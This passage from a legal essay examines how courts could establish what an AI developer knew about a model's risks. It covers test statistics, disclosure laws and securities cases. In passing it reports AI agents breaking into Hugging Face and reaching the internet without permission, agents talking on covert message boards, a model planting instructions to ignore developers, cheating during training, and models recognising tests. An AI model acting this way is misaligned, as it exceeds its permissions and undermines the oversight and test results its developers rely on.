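| *Bank of New England* | All employees together, for knowledge | Only if knowledge is enough, or the company was flagrantly indifferent |
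| False Claims Act, under *SAIC* | Individuals, or a company whose structure kept it ignorant | Only with proof of recklessness or deliberate ignorance |
| Rule 10b-5 | Officials connected with the statement, though courts differ on which | No |
| English senior-manager rule | Senior managers | No |
| English failure to prevent fraud | Anyone acting for the company | No, because nobody committed fraud |
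| Australian corporate culture | The organisation | Only if its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or did not require compliance |
| *Deutsche Wohnen* | Anyone acting for the company | Yes, if it was negligent |

### Laws that send warnings to directors

Legislators can also reduce the problem by requiring companies to pass employees' warnings to senior people. Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of the anonymised reports employees have made internally about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to let employees report such risks anonymously, and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers do not have to share a report with a director or officer whom it accuses of wrongdoing.

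Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) point out in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* that investors could use Connecticut's summaries as evidence that a company knew its public statements were false. The summaries would be especially useful in the Sixth Circuit, where a company can have scienter because a director recklessly disregarded a false statement. New York's RAISE Act may have a similar effect because it requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments, usually every three months. Someone has to collect and check the results before each summary is sent.

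These duties would not have helped in the invented case. The tester did not think anything was wrong, so she would have had no reason to report anything internally. Even if she had, a quarterly summary might have reached the directors weeks after the executive signed. It could also have been too vague to be useful, for example if it read only "one employee raised a concern about test results".

A director who receives the summary of a report but never opens it may lack actual knowledge of the report's contents, although a court could find him negligent or reckless. If he leaves it unopened because he expects it to contradict the company's public statements, he may be wilfully blind.

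### Alerts that nobody reads

Suppose that no human tester saw the six answers, but a monitoring program flagged them and posted an alert on a dashboard that nobody opened. This is a realistic problem. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had not noticed, according to Slabe.

Under current American law, an alert that no one reads probably doesn't give a company actual knowledge. A company knows things through its agents, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as tools rather than agents. A court would therefore look at what people did with the tool. An employee who was supposed to check the alerts but didn't may have been negligent, and one who switched them off to avoid bad news may have been wilfully blind.

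The wording of a statute could change the answer. Under section 387 of California's Penal Code, having convincing information is enough, so a prosecutor might argue that a company "has" whatever is on its servers. The company could reply that information can't convince someone who hasn't seen it.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software makes a trade. Two companies' programs had traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and one side wanted to cancel the trades. Whether it could depended on whether the other side had known about the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and intended, not at the program. That approach works when a person has written the relevant rule in advance, but it is less useful when a monitoring program detects a danger its programmer never imagined.

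The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis argues in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) that the law should sometimes treat companies as knowing the information on their servers. Otherwise they could escape liability by replacing employees with software. He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argued that the notebook serves as his memory, so if it contains a museum's address, Otto knows where the museum is even before he looks it up.

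An alert on a dashboard that nobody opens is not much like Otto's notebook, because nobody relies on it. The comparison is better if the developer relies on the same software to analyse the tests and write the published report. If the software then records the six answers but leaves them out of the report, it seems wrong for the company to benefit from the fact that no employee was involved.

Treating every alert as knowledge would go too far, though. If a monitor flags 10,000 conversations a day and 9,990 are harmless, one unread alert shows only that something might be wrong. A better rule might count an alert as knowledge only after the company has had a reasonable time to review it, with less time for more serious warnings.

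Diamantis has also proposed treating an AI system like an employee if a company controls it and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the necessary state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that such patterns could be hard to prove, and that the company would be liable no matter how good its safeguards were.

### Florida's practical-control proposal

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to base criminal liability on control. About three months after suing OpenAI, he proposed penalties for companies whose AI products take part in crimes. CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that the law would target companies with "practical control" over a product's design, training, deployment and safety settings. These companies could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor or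 a suspension of their activities in the state. The legislature can't consider the idea before March 2027 unless it holds a special session.

It is unclear whether Uthmeier's proposal would require prosecutors to prove a guilty mind. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* reports that nobody had drafted the legislation when he announced it. He said his office was looking into what executives intended and how much they knew, but the proposal as outlined covers any company that owns, controls or distributes a product involved in a crime.

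If control alone were enough, a company could be guilty of a serious crime despite taking every reasonable precaution. Slabe notes that the U.S. Supreme Court has mostly limited criminal liability without fault to regulatory offences with modest penalties. He would instead make developers liable for serious harm caused by their AI systems unless they prove they took reasonable precautions.

"Practical control" may also be hard to apply. One company might train a model, another adapt it and a third run the app that uses it. If the first company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with the right skills can remove its safeguards.

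The proposal also does little to discourage concealment, because a developer that published the six dangerous answers would have as much control over its model as one that hid them. Control could be more useful as a rule of attribution. A court could attribute to the company the knowledge of whoever had practical control over a model's safety settings, whatever their job title, much as Lord Hoffmann did with the managers who bought the shares.

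## When a test result amounts to knowledge of a risk

The attribution rules determine whose knowledge counts as the company's, but they matter only if someone had the relevant knowledge. A Cruise employee who had watched the whole video knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. A tester who has read six dangerous answers knows that the model wrote them, but she may not know how often it would give the public such answers, or whether anyone could build a weapon with its help.

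The company in the hypothetical case might know any of four things: that the behaviour occurs, how often it occurs, whether it would help a real attacker, and whether the model has crossed the threshold in the company's safety policy. It can be certain of one and wrong in good faith about another, so a court has to compare what the company knew with the exact sentence it published.

### What six answers in 200 trials establish

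The logs settle whether the behaviour occurs. The rate is less certain. Six answers in 200 is 3 percent, but a second batch of 200 trials might easily produce three or ten. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval. One common version, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of trials n and the constant z = 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

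With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the 95 percent Wilson interval is (0.0396 ± 0.0255) ÷ 1.0192, or about 1.4 to 6.4 percent. An author who knew these figures could not rely on the test to claim that the model answers requests like those tested less than 1 percent of the time.

A low rate per attempt may not protect against a persistent attacker. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 50 tries is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 percent. That chance is 51 percent if the rate per attempt is at the bottom of the interval and 96 percent if it is at the top. An author who had seen this calculation would find it harder to persuade a jury that he thought 3 percent meant "no meaningful risk".

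Even a perfect score would have left some doubt. A model that gives dangerous help 1.5 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of giving none in 200 trials. The company could then truthfully say that it had found no dangerous answers, but it would not know that the model never gives them.

### How far a result applies outside the test

The interval accounts only for chance, not for whether the testers asked the right questions. Small changes in wording can greatly change the result. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers used another AI model to produce 25 rewrites of harmful queries, which could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

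The 3 percent in the invented case therefore partly reflects how hard the testers tried. More inventive testers might have got 30 percent from the same model. If the company knew that its testers had used only the most obvious wording, it had a reason, which readers lacked, to think the figure might be too low.

OpenAI researchers have checked how well tests before release predict what a model does afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary safety tests cover too few situations, use atypical requests and are easy for models to recognise. The researchers instead took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. The rates they predicted this way were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking",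 in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

A company that had published the forecast of 1.7 would have been wrong by a factor of 21 without knowing it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Williams et al., 2026) notes that severe behaviours may be too rare to sample directly, and gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. If it included none, the developer still wouldn't know whether the failure could happen.

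### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tried 12 models on a wider mix of transcripts. Given one test and one real conversation chosen at random, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

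This matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they state that they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats recognising a test and changing behaviour because of it as separate questions.

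The six dangerous answers could understate or overstate the risk to the public. A model might behave well because it is being watched or, as Li and colleagues point out, badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

Evidence about a particular model might show that a company knew its own test results were unreliable, but general doubts about testing do not. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. A developer that received such a refusal and published only its own favourable scores would know of a good reason to doubt those scores, though it would still not know that the model was dangerous. Omitting that reason could make the developer's report misleading.

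### Disagreement about what a result implies

Whether the six answers would help a real attacker depends on whether they were correct, how much of the work they covered and how easily he could have found the same information elsewhere. The company cannot determine this from the number of answers. Until specialists have examined them, anyone at the company who calls them harmless is only stating a belief.

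Whether the model has crossed the company's threshold depends partly on how the company reads its own policy. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI argued that its framework required extra safeguards only if a high cybersecurity risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not demonstrated. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to meet that standard, according to Fortune (2026). Even if OpenAI's reading was honest and correct in February, it would help the company much less with the July models.

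### "We cannot rule it out"

Developers sometimes say publicly that they do not yet know whether a model poses a risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, meant to stop people from using it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. In a report on the decision, Anthropic said Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

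With this wording, Anthropic admitted that the model had improved and that the company was unsure what the improvement meant, but not that the model could help someone build a weapon. If someone later built one with the model's help, a claimant could use the statement to show that Anthropic had been aware of the risk. But the added safeguards would be evidence that Anthropic had responded to the risk rather than recklessly ignored it. A company would be in a much worse position if it wrote "we cannot rule it out" in a technical report and then let its sales staff promise customers that the model was safe.

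Anthropic's policy required the stricter safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The second condition depends on what the company concluded, which is easier to establish than what a model can do. Under a similar policy, the developer in the invented case would have trouble defending a release without extra safeguards. An author who knew that the reviewers had split three to two could hardly believe the company had determined that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

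The phrase "cannot rule out" can also mislead if the company's specialists have already concluded that the model would help an attacker, because it makes their finding sound like only a possibility.

The table applies these distinctions to sentences the developer in the invented case might publish, assuming whoever wrote them has read all the results.

| Published sentence | Likely classification | Reason |
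|---|---|---|
| "No trial produced dangerous help." | Knowingly false | The author has read the six answers |
| "The model gave no dangerous help in 97 percent of trials." | True, but possibly misleading by omission | Readers would want to know if the author was aware that rewording the requests produced far more failures |
| "Our reviewers found the model below our threshold." | Misleading by omission | It suggests that the reviewers agreed |
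| "Three of our five reviewers found the model below our threshold; two disagreed." | Accurate | It remains accurate even if the majority was wrong |
| "We believe the six answers would not help a real attacker." | Defensible opinion, if sincere | It would mislead if nobody qualified had examined the answers |
| "We cannot rule out that the model would help an attacker." | Accurate, if the company is unsure | It would mislead if the company had already concluded that the model would help |

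### OpenAI's disclosure framework

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI committed to reporting some problems before it understands them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers cases in which a model does something its developers did not intend. The company says it will lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Mint. OpenAI described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc" in the announcement, which is quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

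According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, will take longer. Security and legal obligations can also delay the release of details.

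OpenAI published six reports with the framework. In one, an unreleased model had written instructions into summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI identified 27 affected summaries. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company warned that the reports did not show how often such behaviour occurred or cover every known case. These warnings make it harder to argue that the reports were half-truths, because OpenAI disclosed that the behaviour occurs without implying that it knew how often.

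The framework may also make it harder for OpenAI to defend not disclosing some future cases. Earlier that month Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The company could have made that judgement about significance honestly. But it has now promised to favour disclosure when significance is uncertain, so it could not easily justify withholding a similar case merely because its importance was unclear. If it routinely stayed silent in such cases, a customer might argue that the promise itself was misleading.

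The commitment is voluntary. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events".

### Warnings from inside the company

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July were not aware of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication.

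California's attorney general takes a harsher view, and his office has called the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Mint reports.

A claimant can argue that an ignored warning shows awareness, because a manager who carries on after being told of a specific danger does so by choice. If courts disregarded every warning that managers had rejected, a company could avoid being held to know of a risk by overruling whoever recognized it. Institutions do sometimes ignore bad news. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster.

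The company can answer that one employee's worry does not prove what the company believed. Large developers hear many warnings, some of them mistaken, and after an accident investigators look for the one that came true. If OpenAI's on-call staff examined the alert and sincerely thought it was safe to continue, they believed the opposite of what a claimant would need to prove.

The company's answer is strong against a claim that it knew the danger was real, but weaker against a claim of recklessness, because a manager who rejects a warning may still realise that it could be right. The content of the warning also matters. A manager learns very little from "I have a bad feeling about this model." But if a tester sends him a request that reliably makes the model produce dangerous instructions, he can check it in two minutes. Refusing to check because he expects the request to work would come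 close to wilful blindness.

The two dissenting reviewers in the invented case may be wrong about the threshold, but the company knows that they dissented. It would therefore be making a knowingly false statement if it said "No reviewer raised concerns", even if the majority was right about the model. Under OpenAI's framework, employees whose request for disclosure is overruled can take it to senior leadership. If the developer had a similar rule and the dissenters used it, its leaders could not later say they hadn't known of the disagreement.

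### Judging the risk after the harm

People who know that a disaster happened tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski measured its effect on legal judgements in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They gave participants evidence about the risk of a flood in a city. One group had to decide in advance whether the city should pay for someone to watch a bridge through the winter. Another group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and had to decide whether the city had been negligent. Kamin and Rachlinski told both groups to answer yes if the probability of a flood was above 10 percent.

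Only 24 percent of the first group thought the precaution was necessary, but 57 percent of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it. A third group also learned of the flood and was instructed to beware of hindsight, but the warning made no significant difference.

The experiment concerned negligence rather than knowledge. But jurors often have to infer what an executive knew, and they are more likely to conclude that the executive knew of a danger if it now looks obvious to them.

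Later investigations can make it harder to tell what a company knew earlier. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring tools, then searched its old training records with them. It found that a complex kind of cheating had become more common during one training run. A chart of that increase is good evidence of what the models were doing, but it does not show what anyone at OpenAI had noticed at the time.

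If someone built a weapon with help from the model in the invented case, jurors would find it hard to believe that anyone had honestly considered six dangerous answers trivial. The reviewers' votes would be valuable evidence for both sides, because all five judged the results before anyone knew that a weapon would be built. Two saw a risk above the threshold, so the danger was visible, but the other three did not see it in the same answers.

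## How a company's state of mind is proved

The reviewers' votes would be strong evidence at a trial, but the people suing might never learn that anyone had voted. The company keeps the test logs, drafts and messages on its own systems, and executives rarely write down that they mean to mislead anyone. Outsiders have to infer what someone knew from whatever evidence they can find, and investors must do much of this before the company hands over any documents.

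### Suing without the documents

In most American lawsuits, the claimant files a complaint that makes the claim plausible and then gets discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. In 1995 Congress made this harder for private investors. Under section 78u-4 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, their complaint must already contain specific facts "giving rise to a strong inference" that the defendant had the required state of mind. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, discovery normally stops until the judge rules.

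Congress did not define "strong inference", so the courts had to. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007). Shareholders accused the chief executive of Tellabs, a maker of fibre-optic equipment, of misleading them. The trial judge dismissed their complaint, and they filed a longer one that cited 27 confidential sources. The judge agreed that the new complaint showed misleading statements, but dismissed it because it did not show enough about what the chief executive knew.

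In Tellabs, the Supreme Court told judges to assume that the alleged facts are true, consider them together and compare the guilty explanation with any plausible innocent one. The case continues only if a reasonable person would find the guilty explanation convincing and "at least as compelling" as the innocent one. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this too generous to investors. He asked whether the theft of a jade falcon from a room that only A and B could enter would create a strong inference that B took it. He would have required the guilty explanation to be more plausible than the innocent one, whereas the majority accepted a tie. In 2008 the Seventh Circuit let the shareholders' case proceed.

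Suppose a newspaper reports the six dangerous answers in the invented case, the developer's shares fall, and investors sue over the phrase "no meaningful risk". The investors know about the answers, but not who wrote the phrase, whether that person had seen the logs, or that two reviewers dissented. The judge would probably dismiss the complaint, because whoever wrote the phrase could plausibly have been unaware of the answers. The investors would then never get to read the company's internal messages, even if one asked colleagues to leave the answers out because they would scare investors.

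This rule applies only to private claims under the Securities Exchange Act. A customer who sues for fraud in federal court must describe the false statement in detail but may allege knowledge in general terms. State attorneys general and federal agencies have a bigger advantage, because they can usually demand documents before they decide whether to sue.

### Circumstantial evidence

Judges and juries usually infer a state of mind from what people received, said and did. The table shows how the most common kinds of evidence would apply to the person who wrote the developer's report.

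| Evidence | Guilty explanation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An internal summary lists the six answers, and the public report does not | He knew about them and hid them | He never received the summary, or thought the answers trivial |
| A reviewer emails him a warning, and he does not reply | He understood the problem and carried on | He gets dozens of warnings and misjudged this one |
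| He sells shares after the tests and before the report | He expected the results to come out | He had scheduled the sale months earlier |
| The company admits the problem a week after denying it | It knew all along | It found out that week |
| The report skips its usual check by the head of testing | Someone wanted to avoid her objections | She was on leave and the deadline was close |
| Someone changes "six" to "none" in the test summary | To conceal the answers | A recheck had wrongly cleared them |

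Investors do not need all of these. In *Tellabs*, the company argued that the case should end because its chief executive had no financial motive. The Court replied that personal gain can weigh heavily against a defendant, but that investors can succeed without showing it. A motive that everyone in business shares, such as wanting the company to do well, adds very little to their case.

The combination of evidence often matters more than any single item. An unanswered email or a skipped check has an obvious innocent explanation on its own. But if the author ignored the email, skipped the check and sold his shares in the same week, it is harder to believe that all three have innocent explanations. Vague allegations don't become stronger when combined in this way. Ten former employees who say that "everyone knew" the model was dangerous have not shown that the author knew about the six answers.

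### What Cruise's executives had read

Shalina Kumar, a federal judge in Michigan, applied these rules to a company's claims about its AI in *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), also called *Shamoon v. GM*. GM investors sued after the San Francisco crash that led to Cruise's criminal case. They alleged that GM, Cruise and several executives had misled them about Cruise's driverless cars long before the crash, and that Cruise later misled the press about the crash.

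Several executives said the cars had "Level 4" autonomy. Under an industry standard, a Level 4 car must do all the driving in the conditions it is designed for and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that remote staff took over between 2 and 4 percent of the time and cars often stalled in traffic until someone fetched them. Judge Kumar held that these allegations, if true, made the Level 4 claim false. She then considered each executive's state of mind separately.

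Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board and received quarterly reports and updates on how well the technology was working. Judge Kumar thought this was not enough, because nothing in the complaint connected Barra with the particular facts that made the statement false, such as how often remote staff took over. For the same reason, the judge rejected the claims against two other GM executives and Dan Ammann, Cruise's first chief executive in this period, over their Level 4 statements.

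The investors alleged far more about Kyle Vogt, who succeeded Ammann. They said that he received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened, that Cruise briefed him on every serious safety assessment, and that he got a call "almost every night" about a broken-down car. Wayne West, the chief operating officer, allegedly received the same reports and briefings. The defendants said both men had only been optimistic about a fast-moving technology. Judge Kumar found it at least as likely that they had recklessly disregarded the truth, and let these claims proceed against them and Cruise.

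She distinguished a case about Elon Musk's claims for Tesla's self-driving software, in which investors had not identified any document Musk received that contradicted him. Investors have a much stronger case if they can name a monthly report and the person who read it than if they can show only that an executive followed the technology closely.

Resignations helped the investors' case only when something linked them to the alleged fraud. West's resignation counted against him because he left over his part in the crash and Cruise's response to it. Doug Parks of GM left less than a month after the last bad news about Cruise, but the investors could not explain why that timing was suspicious.

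The claims about the crash depended on what Cruise told the press the next day. It gave reporters a video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and talking points saying the car had stopped immediately after the impact. Cruise's lawyers did not dispute that this was misleading, but suggested that Vogt had wanted to concentrate on investigating the crash and talking to regulators. Judge Kumar could see no legitimate reason for continuing to spread a misleading account in the meantime.

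The judge's finding on Vogt's state of mind relied more on the Quinn Emanuel report than on the contrast between Cruise's public account and the record it had to give regulators. According to the complaint, the report showed that Vogt knew about the dragging and had insisted that "nothing would be shared or done" with the media without his approval. Cruise had published the report, which gave investors the inside evidence that they could not get through discovery. Pao and colleagues read the decision as a comparison between the public account and the regulatory record, and the judge did consider both. She noted that Cruise had told some regulators about the dragging while keeping the full video from others, and that the public learned the truth only when California suspended Cruise's permit.

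Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026) reports that Judge Kumar dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its executives in February 2026 because they had not made the statements still in dispute. The case continues without them, and no jury has decided what Vogt or West knew. By June the investors were asking the judge to let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon, et al v. General Motors Company et al*.

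### SolarWinds and its password

The SEC does not have to meet the *Tellabs* test. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, after hackers working for a foreign state had used SolarWinds's software to get into the systems of many companies and government agencies. The SEC sued partly over a statement on the company's website that described its security practices, including its use of strong passwords. It compared that statement with internal assessments of the same practices.

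The SEC alleged that employees knew the company's password controls were weak. A security researcher had allegedly warned the company and Brown that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", was publicly available. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case but kept the fraud claim over the website statement. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024) reports that the judge thought the SEC had "easily" alleged Brown's scienter, given the internal assessments. The judge also attributed Brown's state of mind to the company, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*.

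An AI developer could face a similar claim over a safety page it has not updated. If the company promises on the page that testers check every model for weapons knowledge, but the head of testing has read in an internal review that they often skip this check, the SEC could compare the two documents. It would still have to show that the head of testing was responsible for the page or knew its contents.

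The SEC never proved its allegations. The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed to settle, according to Inside Privacy's *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses SolarWinds Litigation*, but in November the agency permanently dropped the case instead. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the agency was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. The 2024 ruling therefore shows what a judge will accept as a sufficient allegation, but it did not establish what Brown believed.

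### Advice from lawyers

Even after discovery begins, a company can withhold some of the most revealing documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers. The developer could refuse to produce a lawyer's email about how to describe the six answers, but it could not withhold the test logs by attaching them to that email.

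Attorney-client privilege does not apply if a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia applied this exception to research on teenagers. The District had sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, under the District's consumer-protection law. Meta handed over four documents, then demanded them back as privileged. They were messages from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers.

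In two of the four documents, the lawyers advised removing passages showing that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were, because government investigators could use them. Another described efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk of lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content. Other claimants were already suing Meta over teenagers' mental health at the time.

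The District argued that Meta had waived attorney-client privilege by discussing its research publicly. A senior executive had said in a 2021 interview that Meta did not commission research and then brush it "under the carpet". Judge Williams rejected this argument because the executive had not revealed any legal advice. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception. She did not have to identify a particular crime, because in the District of Columbia the exception also covers misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system".

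Probable cause is a low standard, and Judge Williams said she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on the advice. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. That would be a good answer to a charge of destroying evidence, but a weaker one to a claim that researchers softened reports before executives or the public saw them.

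The Washington judge refused to reconsider her order, but other judges may not follow it. In January 2026 a federal judge in California held that the exception did not cover certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to Field in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026). In July the District's highest court declined to overturn the Washington order. *Case Updates* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supported Meta's position, explains that the court found no "clear and indisputable error". The court could have reached that result even if it thought she was wrong, so its decision did not endorse her reasoning.

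Privilege can also make it harder for an honest company to defend itself. If the person who wrote the developer's report says he believed it was accurate because the company's lawyers had approved it, the investors will want to see what he told the lawyers and what they replied. Courts generally don't let a defendant rely on legal advice while keeping it secret, so the company may have to give up its privilege to use its best evidence of good faith.

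### Deleted messages and thin answers

A company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence. Under the 1995 law, anyone who knows what a securities complaint alleges must also preserve relevant documents while discovery is paused, and a judge can punish a wilful failure to do so.

In federal court, the consequences of failing to keep electronic messages depend on the company's intent. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if the company should have kept the messages, did not take reasonable steps to do so and cannot replace them. If the company was merely careless, the judge can order only what is necessary to repair the harm to the other side, such as letting that side tell the jury about the loss. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to keep them from being used in the lawsuit.

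Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless employees changed a setting. Even after the lawsuits over its Play Store had begun, Google left employees to decide which chats to save. In 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had intended to keep the chats out of the case. At the trial of Epic Games's claim that year, he told the jurors they could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google, and they found against the company.

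If the developer's chat system deleted all messages after 30 days, and nobody expected a lawsuit when it deleted the ones about the six answers, a court would probably draw no inference from their loss. If the head of communications instead turned on automatic deletion the day after a reporter asked about the tests, a jury might well conclude that she had something to hide. But jurors would still have to decide what the messages said, because she might have been protecting a colleague from embarrassment over an unrelated remark.

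Companies can also frustrate an investigation by responding inadequately, as California alleges OpenAI did. The state's attorney general opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the company supplied only a "smattering" of already public material, some of its own blog posts, and a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders that described certain incidents in general terms. The attorney general's office also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about at least 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents.

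OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company's effort to understand the problem had been "extensive and transparent", and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general to share information. This general defence does not explain the company's choice of what to redact.

An incomplete answer to a subpoena is weak evidence of what a company knew months earlier. OpenAI had less than two months to respond before the state sued, and companies often redact trade secrets, security details and legal advice. It would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI refused a judge's order to produce particular records. So far, the dispute mostly shows that even a government with subpoena powers may have to sue before it sees the internal messages that would show whether OpenAI ignored the warning signs or missed them.

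### Employees who come forward

An insider can often say who saw which document and when, which outsiders don't know. Much of the detail about Vogt came from former employees whom the investors did not name in the complaint. Some courts give anonymous witnesses less weight because a judge who has to compare explanations cannot tell whether an unnamed source has a grudge. A witness who describes her job and explains how she knew what the chief executive had read is more persuasive than one who repeats office gossip.

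California's SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation, depending on what they report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a suspected breach of the law, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It is unclear how far this group extends beyond a developer's safety team. Neither protection covers contractors, whom developers often hire to test models.

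To be protected, an employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company broke the law or created a specific and substantial danger to the public, but she does not have to be right. A dissenting reviewer in the invented case would probably qualify if she told the attorney general that "no meaningful risk" was misleading, because she had examined the six answers and knew that the report left out her vote. She would keep her protection even if a court later decided that the report was accurate.

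The act uses a lower standard for the anonymous reporting channel that large developers must provide. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. LawAI points out that an employee who is sincere but has no reasonable basis for her fear can properly use the channel, but she has no claim under the act if someone reveals her identity and the company punishes her.

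Confidentiality agreements cannot lawfully block these reports. SB 53 prohibits developers from making or enforcing a contract that stops a covered employee from disclosing the relevant information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Federal securities rules likewise prohibit companies from using such agreements to obstruct reports to the SEC about possible violations. SB 53's list does not include journalists or investors' lawyers, so an employee who helped investors satisfy *Tellabs* by describing the reports her chief executive had read could lose the act's protection and be sued for breach of contract. A court might, but would not necessarily, refuse to enforce the contract on public policy grounds.

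The state can fine a developer only $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The employee's own lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Records the new laws create

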